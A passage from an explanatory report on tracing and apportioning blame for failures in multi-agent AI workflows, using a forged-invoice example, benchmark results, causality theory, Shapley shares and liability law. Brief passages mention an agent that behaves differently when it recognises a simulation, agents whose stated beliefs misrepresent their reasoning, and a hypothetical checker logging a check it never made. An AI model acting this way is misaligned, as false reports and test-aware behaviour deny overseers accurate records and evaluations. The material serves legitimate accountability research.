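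ReCast's score is the highest but probably the least useful. ReCast found the exact step in 91.4 percent of test cases from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures whose developers made each one by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting one error. Jin and colleagues had trained ReCast on other cases from the same collection, so it could learn what an inserted error looks like. *VERSE* (2026) gives an idea of how results on inserted errors and real failures can differ. Its tracer found the exact step in 36.9 percent of traces with an inserted fault, but on real failures its first choice was a step that people had flagged only 22.6 percent of the time. The two sets of traces also differed in other ways.

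### Correcting one step and running the rest again

DCFA and A2P predict what a correction would do without rerunning the task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished log isn't enough to tell whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They say anyone who claims a cause should go back to that point, change one thing and run the task again, or use a method that has been validated against such reruns.

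The invoice company could test the checker's step like this:

1. Restore the files, the supplier list and the agents' messages to their state just after the checker reported, in a copy of the workflow with a simulated bank.
2. Leave the checker's report as it was and run the rest 20 times. A run succeeds if it pays the genuine invoices and sends nothing to an unverified account. Suppose 2 succeed, because the payer run happens to compare the number with the one on file.
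3. Change the report to "The name on this account does not match the supplier" and run the rest another 20 times. Suppose 15 succeed.

The correction raised the success rate from 10 to 75 percent. If it had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 15,000 such tests. The 95 percent interval for the gap is wide, from about 35 to 81 percentage points, but well above zero.

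A single rerun would be much less reliable. At these rates, one in ten useless corrections would appear to work, and the correction that works would appear useless a quarter of the time. Because agents behave randomly, the earliest fix has to be defined as the earliest step whose correction raises the success rate by some margin, which the company should choose before it sees the results. The point of no return is harder to establish. Even if all 20 reruns fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, and no number of failures proves that every continuation fails.

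The company should test the reader's step too. Suppose correcting it leads to 18 successes in 20. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 15 and 18 about four times in ten, so the test can't show which correction works better. Correcting the reader's step is still the earliest fix.

The wording of the correction matters as much as the number of runs. If the company tells the payer run "this invoice is forged", nearly every rerun will succeed, but the payer run could not have known that. A fair correction contains only what the agent could have found out at the time. Any extra message about account numbers might also make later agents more careful, wherever it appears. REFLECT, one of the methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, checks for this by also testing a harmless placebo message and the same repair at a different step. If those changes help just as much, the reruns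 give no reason to single out the suspected step.

TraceElephant's reruns are more limited. The investigating agent proposes up to three suspect steps, inserts guidance at each one, and observes the next three steps instead of finishing the task. Chen and colleagues stopped early because many of the tasks would fail for other reasons. A short rerun shows whether the guidance improves the agents' immediate behaviour, but it doesn't test either definition, since both depend on the final outcome.

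### What a rerun can't restore

A rerun is only informative if it starts from the same situation as the original run, and that is hard to check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 situations in a test environment whose tools failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 situations.

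The script reached the same final result every time, so the flaw might not have misled anyone who looked only at outcomes. Still, the invoice company should first rerun its trace without any correction and compare the result with the log, because comparing restored copies with each other wouldn't reveal the flaw. The company probably can't make a rented model repeat its output exactly, since the provider controls the hardware and may have replaced the model by then. If so, it has to compare success rates over many reruns.

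Outside systems also change. A week after the payment, the bank may have blocked the forger's account and somebody may have fixed the supplier file. If the company reran the workflow against the live systems, all 40 runs might succeed, and the checker's step would appear not to matter. Replaying each tool's recorded answers avoids this problem up to the corrected step. After that step, the agents may ask a question that they didn't ask in the original run, such as who owns the account, and the log doesn't contain the answer. The company then has to supply a realistic answer or discard the run.

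An agent's mistake may also have changed the systems. If the reader run wrote the forged number into the supplier file as well as its message, the company would have to restore the file and correct the message. Correcting only the message would create a situation that could never have occurred, with a correct message alongside a wrong file.

Irreversible actions rule out live reruns. In the example, 18 of the unchanged runs and 5 of the corrected ones fail. If each failed run sent 48,000 euros, the test would cost 1.1 million euros. A simulated bank avoids the loss, but an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently, as Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5 suggest.

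### From benchmarks to incidents

Benchmarks make the task easier in several ways, so a 50 percent step score doesn't mean that an investigator will find the cause of half of all incidents. One way is that they give each failure a single right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step they thought had caused each of 289 failures. The experts differed in up to about 60 percent of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good approach. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

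In and colleagues conclude that models are better at attribution than Who&When scores suggest, because the benchmark counts a reasonable answer as wrong if the annotators chose another. When they asked models several times, the answers covered much of what the experts had said. This is a good reason to treat the output as a list of possible steps. ReCast's first choice was right in 36 percent of cases on one TraceElephant system, but the labelled step was among its top five in 78 percent. The company could then test those five with reruns. A longer list doesn't show which step caused the failure, though, and failures with several joint causes may have no single answer.

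Some failures have no decisive action. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer-service tasks, looking for the earliest change to the database after which the right result was no longer possible. They found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up, and the failure was labeled at the step where it stopped. On sets made up mostly of such failures, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. The share of failures with a decisive action varied widely, and on one newer set of telephone-support tasks it was 87 percent. Before trusting a high score, a buyer of attribution software should ask how a rule that doesn't read the cases, such as always naming the last step, would have scored on them.

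Benchmark tasks also have a known goal, and investigators often get the right answer along with the log. Without that answer, the best step score on TraceElephant falls from 33.3 to 27.6 percent. In a real incident, people may first have to decide what would have counted as success. In the Hugging Face case, finding the step that kept the agents from their flag would explain the failed task but not the break-in.

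Sometimes a defect in the task causes the failure, as it would if the company had asked its agents to pay an invoice that was not yet due. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests to distinguish agents' failures from defective tasks. Its best version came close to human agreement on a software benchmark, but weaker models too often classified agents' mistakes as task defects.

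Real incidents also produce longer logs, which make the wrong step harder to find. On Who&When, the early methods found the right step about 15 percent of the time in logs of ten entries and almost never in logs approaching a hundred. METR's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were far longer. Errors near the beginning are also harder to find. In Magentic-One, one of the systems in TraceElephant, the step score was 52 percent for errors in the last third of the trace and 8 percent for those in the first third. Wang and colleagues' method is wrong more often than it is right, and they sensibly warn that it is a diagnostic aid and not "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability".

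Finally, benchmark logs are complete and accurate. Chen and colleagues recorded every request and reply through a separate program between the agents and the model, so no agent could leave anything out. If a company's log is incomplete, the decisive step may be missing. A false entry is worse because it misdirects the search. If the checker run reported an ownership check that it never made, an attribution method would probably trace the failure to the payer instead of the checker. A rerun offers some protection because the simulated bank will have no record of a query about who owns the account.

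## Dividing responsibility when several actions combine

Failure attribution looks for one decisive step, but at least three runs contributed to the invoice loss: the reader, the checker and the payer. To compare them, the company needs a measure of how much each action contributed. Several such measures exist, and they give different results for the same payment.

### Joint and duplicated causes

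Under Thompson's test, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works fairly well when causes are joint, meaning that all of them were necessary for the outcome. Correcting any one of the three runs would have saved the money, so all three are causes, though the test can't rank them.

The but-for test fails when two actions are each enough to cause the same loss. Suppose the orchestrator had started two reader runs on the same invoice, both had copied the forged number, and either copy was enough for the payment to go ahead. The money would still have gone without the first reader, or without the second. By the but-for test, neither reader caused the loss, although the false number came only from them.

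The but-for test also fails when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw therefore didn't cause the bottle to shatter, which is absurd.

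### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by holding some of the other facts fixed while changing the act. The investigator first writes the situation as variables connected by equations. In the two-reader case, each agent's variable is 1 if it made its mistake and 0 if it didn't:

> loss = (reader 1 or reader 2) and checker and payer

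An act X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ only if both really happened. There must also be some set of other variables W, held at values w, for which a different act x′ would have prevented the outcome:

> (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

M stands for the equations and u for the background circumstances. The arrows mean "set to", and ¬φ means the outcome doesn't occur. A further condition excludes unnecessary parts from a cause, so dropping a match can be a cause of a fire but dropping a match and sneezing can't.

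The versions of the definition differ mainly in which values w may take. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, allow values other than the actual ones, within limits. The investigator may therefore suppose that reader 2 had flagged the number. The loss then depends on reader 1, so reader 1 is a cause, and so, by the same argument, is reader 2. Halpern's 2015 version allows only the actual values. Correcting reader 1's mistake while leaving reader 2's in place would not prevent the loss, so neither mistake is a cause alone. The two mistakes together are a cause, and each is part of it.

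Both versions handle the bottle by adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hit it, which it didn't. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't. More generally, Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a model can show which of two possible causes produced the outcome only if it includes a variable that would differ between them, such as the side on which a bullet entered. For the invoice company, that variable is whose copy of the number the payer run used. Without a record of it, the investigator can't distinguish between the two readers.

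### Degrees and shares

A cause in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility:

> degree = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this action becomes decisive. An action that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner has degree 1, because any of them could have changed the result alone.

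In the original invoice case, the loss would not have happened if the reader, the checker or the payer had acted differently, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. With two readers, correcting the second is the one other change needed to make the first decisive, so each reader has degree 1/2. The checker and the payer still have degree 1.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, divides a fixed total instead. If all the agents started out behaving correctly and then made their actual mistakes one at a time, at some point one more mistake would be enough to cause the loss. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its mistake is that one.

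With three agents there are 6 orders. The loss occurs only once all three mistakes are in place, and each agent comes last in 2 of the 6 orders, so each share is 1/3. With two readers there are 24 orders. Reader 1 completes the loss only when it comes after the checker and payer but before reader 2, which happens in 2 orders, so its share is 2/24, or 1/12. The checker completes the loss in the 6 orders where it comes last and in the 4 where it comes third, after the payer and one reader. Its share is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and the payer's is the same.

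| | Degree, one reader | Shapley share, one reader | Degree, two readers | Shapley share, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Checker | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Payer | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the company charged the 48,000 euros to the agents' teams by Shapley share, a single reader's team would pay 16,000 euros. If two readers made the same mistake, each reader's team would pay 4,000 euros, and the checker's team would pay 20,000 instead of 16,000, even though the checker did nothing different.

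The measures give different results because they are defined differently. The degree is how close an action came to deciding the outcome by itself, and the degrees need not add up to 1. The Shapley value divides exactly one loss among the agents. It gives the readers smaller shares because either could replace the other, and the others get larger shares because the total is fixed. Nothing could replace the checker. This helps an engineer decide where to put a better control, but it is an odd way to divide a bill, since the reader team halves its share by making its mistake twice. If the company counted both reader runs as one configured agent, every share would go back to 1/3.

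Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend the Shapley value with three conditions. The shares of blame must add up to the group's total, they mustn't depend on what the agents are called, and if an agent adds more to every possible group in one situation than in another, its share mustn't be smaller in the first. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that no other formula satisfies all three. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value therefore has to reject at least one condition, and the first is the easiest to doubt. The philosopher David Cooper compared group fault to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of it.

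Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't distinguish between being the only decisive actor and being one of many. A sole voter who elects a candidate 1–0 has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred people on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, though most of the hundred would feel less responsible. Halpern cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly as this measure does, but later work suggests that they also consider how many different ways an action could have been decisive.

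### Knowledge and intention

An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern use the word "blame" for a measure that does. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

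Suppose the product team left the ownership check out of the checker's instructions, thinking there was a 1 percent chance that a forged account number would reach the workflow that year. The omission's degree of responsibility would be 1 if such a number came and 0 otherwise, since there would be no loss to cause. The team's blame is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. But if anyone who read the fraud statistics would have put the chance at 20 percent, the team's blame relative to what it should have known is 0.2. Chockler and Halpern allow either set of beliefs, and most of the argument is about which to use. The choice is even harder for an agent run, because its stated beliefs are poor evidence of what it believed, as Anthropic learned from Claude Mythos 5.

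The measure mostly leaves out intention. Chockler and Halpern say that capturing it would take a fuller model of motives and preferences. In the invoice case, the forger's act has degree 1, the same as the checker's, so the degrees alone are not enough to distinguish a thief from a program that followed incomplete instructions.

Beliefs can also leave every member of a group with almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint is pointless, and overfishes too. Each fisherman's blame is close to zero because he was right that his own catch made no difference. The same could happen with the managers at the invoice company if each assumed that somebody else had arranged the ownership check.

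Friedenberg and Halpern first assign blame to the group as a whole. They consider how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, then reduce that figure according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. Fishermen with no common language would therefore bear much less blame as a group than managers who needed only one meeting. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

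For example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and the bill fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the others was 60 percent likely to vote yes and that members could raise those chances by pressuring colleagues. Her blame is 0.073, out of 0.390 for the group. If changing her own vote had been a quarter as burdensome for her, her blame would have been 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have pressured the others more.

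### Agents that react to one another

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent one action, whereas agents in a workflow act repeatedly and respond to what others have done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how definitions of causation can give the wrong answer when agents respond to each other. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water in that case, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

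Under their own definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative as it had when it acted. They compared the definitions on the card game Goofspiel. In most games with 12 actions in total, the but-for test broke this rule for three or more actions, and Halpern's definition broke it for two or more. Correcting for the definitions' faults changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the method used to assign them.

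Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that, under Chockler and Halpern's formula, an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being more persistent. An assassin who poisons the water once has degree 1, but one who would have tried again if the first attempt hadn't happened has degree 1/2, because an investigator must cancel two actions to save the victim. By the same reasoning, a payer run programmed to retry would look half as responsible as one that sends the money once. The methods they propose give the assassin degree 1 in both cases.

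A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the effect of a single decision among everything that followed it. In its simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treated a patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a drug to raise blood pressure instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had about an 82 percent chance of success. Of that effect, 45.6 percent came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards and 54.4 percent from changes in the patient's condition. The method uses Shapley values to divide the 45.6 percent between the clinician and the AI.

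Both studies used simulations whose rules the researchers knew or could assume. Nobody has the equations for a language model, so investigators have to estimate the effects by rerunning the task. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws an agent's decision from the same model and lets the run continue. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, testing each step while the other stays wrong can blame each for the whole failure. Shah therefore estimates Shapley values, which divide the failure between the steps. In a three-step test where two steps had to go wrong together, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the correct 0.455, 0.455 and 0. The correct total is 0.91 rather than 1 because the failure would have occurred 9 percent of the time even if both steps had been redrawn. The test used a small set of equations with a known answer, so it checks the arithmetic but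 not how well the method works on real agents.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of corrected and uncorrected behaviour, so running each 20 times would take 320 runs. Twenty agents have more than a million combinations, which is why Shah samples orders at random. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that these values come from altered executions, not from the original trace. Once the reader run's message changes, later agents may do things they didn't do in the original run, and the shares partly reflect those altered runs.

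### A payment that most checkers reject

Sometimes the rule for combining judgments causes the bad outcome. The standard example is the discursive dilemma, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in court decisions in 1986 and Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed mathematically in 2002. In the version in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable only if both are true. One judge can accept both points, another only the first, and the third only the second. Each point then has a majority, although two of the three judges think the defendant isn't liable.

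A payment workflow can do the same. Suppose three checker agents review the forged invoice, and the system takes a majority vote on each question and pays if both answers are yes:

| | Is this a known supplier? | Does the account belong to it? | Would this checker pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker B | Yes | No | No |
| Checker C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

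The system pays, although two of the three checkers would have refused. Checker B was one of those two, and it answered both questions correctly. But its "yes" to the first question was decisive, because a "no" would have left only one vote in favour. B's answer therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss, even though it would be unreasonable to blame B.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Many also call this a responsibility gap, the name Matthias used for the problem with learning machines. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) lists these uses separately. A unanimous vote can create a void. If all three checkers approve a payment by majority rule, none of them could have stopped it alone, so on the stricter view none is responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula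 gives each checker a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so by their measure there is no void.

Braham and van Hees proved in 2018 that voids are hard to prevent by design. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), they showed that a group decision of the discursive-dilemma kind with neither a void nor "fragmentation" must be a dictatorship, in which one agent determines the decision. Fragmentation means that different members are responsible for different features of the outcome, much as B and C each supplied one of the two answers. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) reach a similar result for agents who can see each other's moves. They find that only an "elected dictatorship" has no gap. This is roughly a procedure in which earlier moves determine which single agent makes the final decision.

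That is less alarming for payments than it sounds. If a workflow sends every changed account number to the head of accounts payable, that person decides the risky cases, much like an elected dictator. The company could also let any checker veto a payment. Each checker who approved a bad payment could then have stopped it, so the payment would leave no responsibility void. There would still be a void when two checkers refuse a payment, because neither could have changed the result alone, but a company rarely needs to hold anyone responsible for stopping a theft.

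Pettit argues that a group organised to reach its own judgments can be responsible in its own right, even for decisions that most members reject. This suits a court or a company, which lasts and can explain itself, but not three checker runs that have no money and disappear within minutes. The product team that designed the rule is a better candidate. It chose to count votes question by question, could have worked out from a small table that this might approve payments most checkers opposed, and could have used a veto instead. However, if a committee chose the rule by a unanimous vote, the same gap in responsibility can arise over that choice. Work on higher-order responsibility addresses this regress by looking for someone responsible for the gap itself.

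### Who and what the model includes

Shares shrink quickly as the number of contributors grows. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/501. If ten readers had copied the forged number, each would have degree 1/10 and a Shapley share of 1/660, or about 73 of the 48,000 euros. With a hundred readers, each share would be about 9 cents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and if any one of them could have done the work of the rest, none would have a degree above 1/700.

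But adding agents doesn't reduce the responsibility of someone who could have stopped them all. The checker keeps degree 1 whether there are two readers or a hundred. If ending OpenAI's evaluation after the alert of 27 June would have prevented the attack, the decision to continue has degree 1 no matter how many agents took part. A company that divides a loss only among its agents will overlook such decisions.

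Whether such a decision appears in the model depends on who draws it up. Halpern accepts that no model is uniquely right, and sees it as an advantage that the definition shifts the dispute to which model fits the world better. But small changes to the model can change what counts as a cause. In an example Halpern discusses, a candidate wins 17 to 2, and the two losing votes are not causes of the victory. Adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes them causes under the earlier definitions.

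Omissions are harder to handle. Halpern describes a patient whose doctor forgets to treat him in a hospital with 99 other doctors. Any of them could have given the medicine, so if the model includes their failures to act, all 100 doctors count as causes of the illness. In the invoice case, suppose 97 other employees could each have prevented the payment by phoning the supplier. If the model includes their failures to call along with the three agents' mistakes, it has 100 necessary conditions. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1 percent. The checker's bill falls from 16,000 euros to 480, so anyone who expects a large share has a reason to propose a longer list of causes.

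Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and to count an omission as a cause only if acting would have been at least as normal. Doctors don't normally treat patients assigned to somebody else, so the other 99 doctors' omissions no longer count, and neither would those of the 97 employees. Halpern concedes that this gives the modeller even more freedom, because a suitable ranking can rule out almost any cause. In the original workflow, looking up the account's owner was nobody's job, so a careless ranking would treat the missing check as normal and exclude the most important omission in the case. The company avoids this if it has already written down that the head of accounts payable is accountable for payments to the wrong party, because leaving out the check then departs from an agreed duty.

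*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of calculating responsibility. Under its approach, a causal measure shows how much a party contributed but not who bears responsibility, so a further step maps the measurements to the parties behind a deployment. If those parties have agreed in advance how much weight each kind of responsibility carries, their shares can be calculated, and an institution takes whatever responsibility remains. Agreeing on the weights is the hard part, because that agreement can't be derived from a trace.

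The invoice company should therefore agree on the list of actors and omissions before anyone calculates a share, then repeat the calculation with each reasonable change the parties propose. If the product team's share stays between 30 and 40 percent, that range is a fair starting point for dividing the cost. If it varies from 1 to 40 percent, the parties disagree about who should have done what, and they should discuss that directly.

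## What the law does when no single party is clearly at fault

A court can order somebody to pay for a loss even when nobody can calculate how much each agent contributed to it. An agent run isn't a legal person, so the court has to decide which person or company pays and how much the claimant must prove first, which is often much less than an engineer would want to know.

### Companies that blame their software

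In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, as the lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

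Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission", according to the extract in Daly, Allan and Low's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). It held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Kolhe's lesson from the case, in *The Attribution Gap* (2026), is that Air Canada had no record of who configured or authorised the chatbot. The tribunal didn't need such a record to reach its decision, and Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software.

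California put the same principle into statute with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached that result anyway.

AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that it acted on its own. When three companies' agents interact, all three companies therefore lose that defence, although Anita Srinivasan objects that the statute doesn't specify which one does. The statute also doesn't settle how they divide the damages. Each can still argue that its agent didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. If the invoice company had rented its payer agent and sued the payments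 firm in California, the firm couldn't argue that the payer run had acted on its own. It would have a much better defence in arguing that the invoice company had never arranged for anyone to check who owned the account.

Later cases have begun to reach companies further up the chain. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. Google had supplied the underlying model and, as Kolhe notes, could have been liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether it was. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, an insurer is suing OpenAI for the cost of fighting legal documents that ChatGPT helped a claimant write. Each case concerns a single chatbot, and neither resolves who is liable when one company's agent hands work to another's.

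### Who bears the 48,000 euros

The supplier has the easiest claim. The company owes it money under a contract, and paying a stranger doesn't settle that debt. The supplier has to prove that it delivered the goods and wasn't paid, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the agents that did the reading, checking or paying.

Some courts make an exception when the supplier's own carelessness helped the forger, for example by letting somebody take over its email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a US appeals court sent a dispute over redirected payments for cars back for trial to decide which side had been better placed to prevent the fraud. To make this argument, a company needs the forged invoice and the email it came with. It also needs to show that its own checks were reasonable, which the invoice company would struggle to do.

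The bank might owe the company a refund. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before they send a euro transfer, and to warn the customer if the two don't match. A bank that skips this check may have to refund the payment. If the bank did send a warning and the payer run made the payment anyway, the company bears the loss. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, and a company with many invoices might well have done so. The bank's reply to the payer run could therefore affect whether the company recovers the 48,000 euros, so the payment record should contain the full reply, not just the word "accepted".

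Contract law already has rules for software that acts without a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, calls such a program an "electronic agent" and allows two of them to form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. If the payer agent and a supplier's agent agreed to move a due date, both companies would be bound.

However, the action must be attributable to the company. Under the 1999 law, a party can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works. A signed token naming the run and employee 317 would be good evidence. The same rule protects the real supplier, because the forged invoice wasn't the supplier's act and so couldn't change where the company had to send the money.

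### Hospital staff, hunters and payer runs

Long before software, courts dealt with harm that couldn't be traced to one person. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The claimant doesn't always have to identify the employee. In *Cassidy v. Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient left an English hospital with a useless hand and couldn't show which member of staff had treated him badly. The hospital had to pay because all of them worked for it.

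A court would probably treat an agent run as the company's own tool, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot, because a run isn't an employee. The result is much the same as it would be if it were. If one of five payer runs emptied a customer's account, the customer wouldn't need to know which one, because all five belonged to the company. The shared service account that obstructs the company's investigation would hardly matter to the customer's claim.

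An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's act even if it never authorised that act. In 1862, an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who had raced a rival bus against orders. Srinivasan is therefore too strict in arguing that the doctrine fails for agents because it requires a principal who authorised the specific action. But a business usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, so if the payer agent belonged to a payments firm, a court would first have to decide whose tool it was.

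Once several companies are liable for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the claimant collect the whole amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the rest. Suppose the invoice company sues the payments firm that rented it the payer agent and the currency company that passed on the transfer. The court puts 40 percent of the fault on the invoice company itself for the missing check, 40 percent on the payments firm and 20 percent on the currency company. It matters a great deal whether the currency company can pay:

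| | Payments firm pays | Currency company pays | Invoice company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | 19,200 | 9,600 | 19,200 |
| Currency company bankrupt, joint and several liability | 28,800 | 0 | 19,200 |
| Currency company bankrupt, each liable only for its own share | 19,200 | 0 | 28,800 |

Joint and several liability moves the risk of a bankrupt defendant from the claimant to the other defendants. Srinivasan argues that without a record of each hand-over, a court has no basis for dividing fault. Under this rule, however, the claimant can be paid first, and the defendants must then trace and divide the fault among themselves at their own expense. The claimant still has to show that each defendant it sues contributed to the loss. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the contracts between the parties might decide the case before this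 rule becomes relevant.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California both fired carelessly towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Under the usual standard of proof, the victim would have lost against both, since each was only 50 percent likely to have fired it. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his, and since neither could, both were liable.

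The invoice company could use this rule if it had rented a reader agent from each of two vendors. Suppose both readers carelessly copied the forged number, the payer run used one of the copies, and no record shows which. Each vendor would have to prove that the payer used the other's copy. If both readers came from one vendor, the rule would make no difference, because that vendor would pay either way.

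The rule doesn't cover every case in which the responsible party can't be identified, because both hunters in *Summers* had been careless. If five firms each supplied one payer run, all five used the same account, and only one sent money to the forger, then four of the firms did nothing wrong. A court following *Summers* wouldn't make the firms prove their innocence. A closer precedent is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the same court expected all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him to explain what had happened, although some were surely innocent. A court would have less sympathy for a company that chose to put five firms' agents on one account.

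### Europe's logging duties

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law that requires AI logs, but the requirement doesn't cover most agents and hasn't yet taken effect for the rest. Under Article 12, providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic event logging over the system's lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks, track the system's performance after sale, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, the same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would rule out a junior employee who can't stop a payment.

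These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July amendment, moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Paying suppliers isn't among the fields the law firm names, so the invoice company probably won't have these duties even in 2028.

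Complying with Article 12 also wouldn't guarantee that the logs show who did what. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant, and the article doesn't mention a principal or a delegation chain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is an ambitious reading of the law, since a regulator could accept a much thinner log, but it's sound advice on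 what a company will wish it had kept.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

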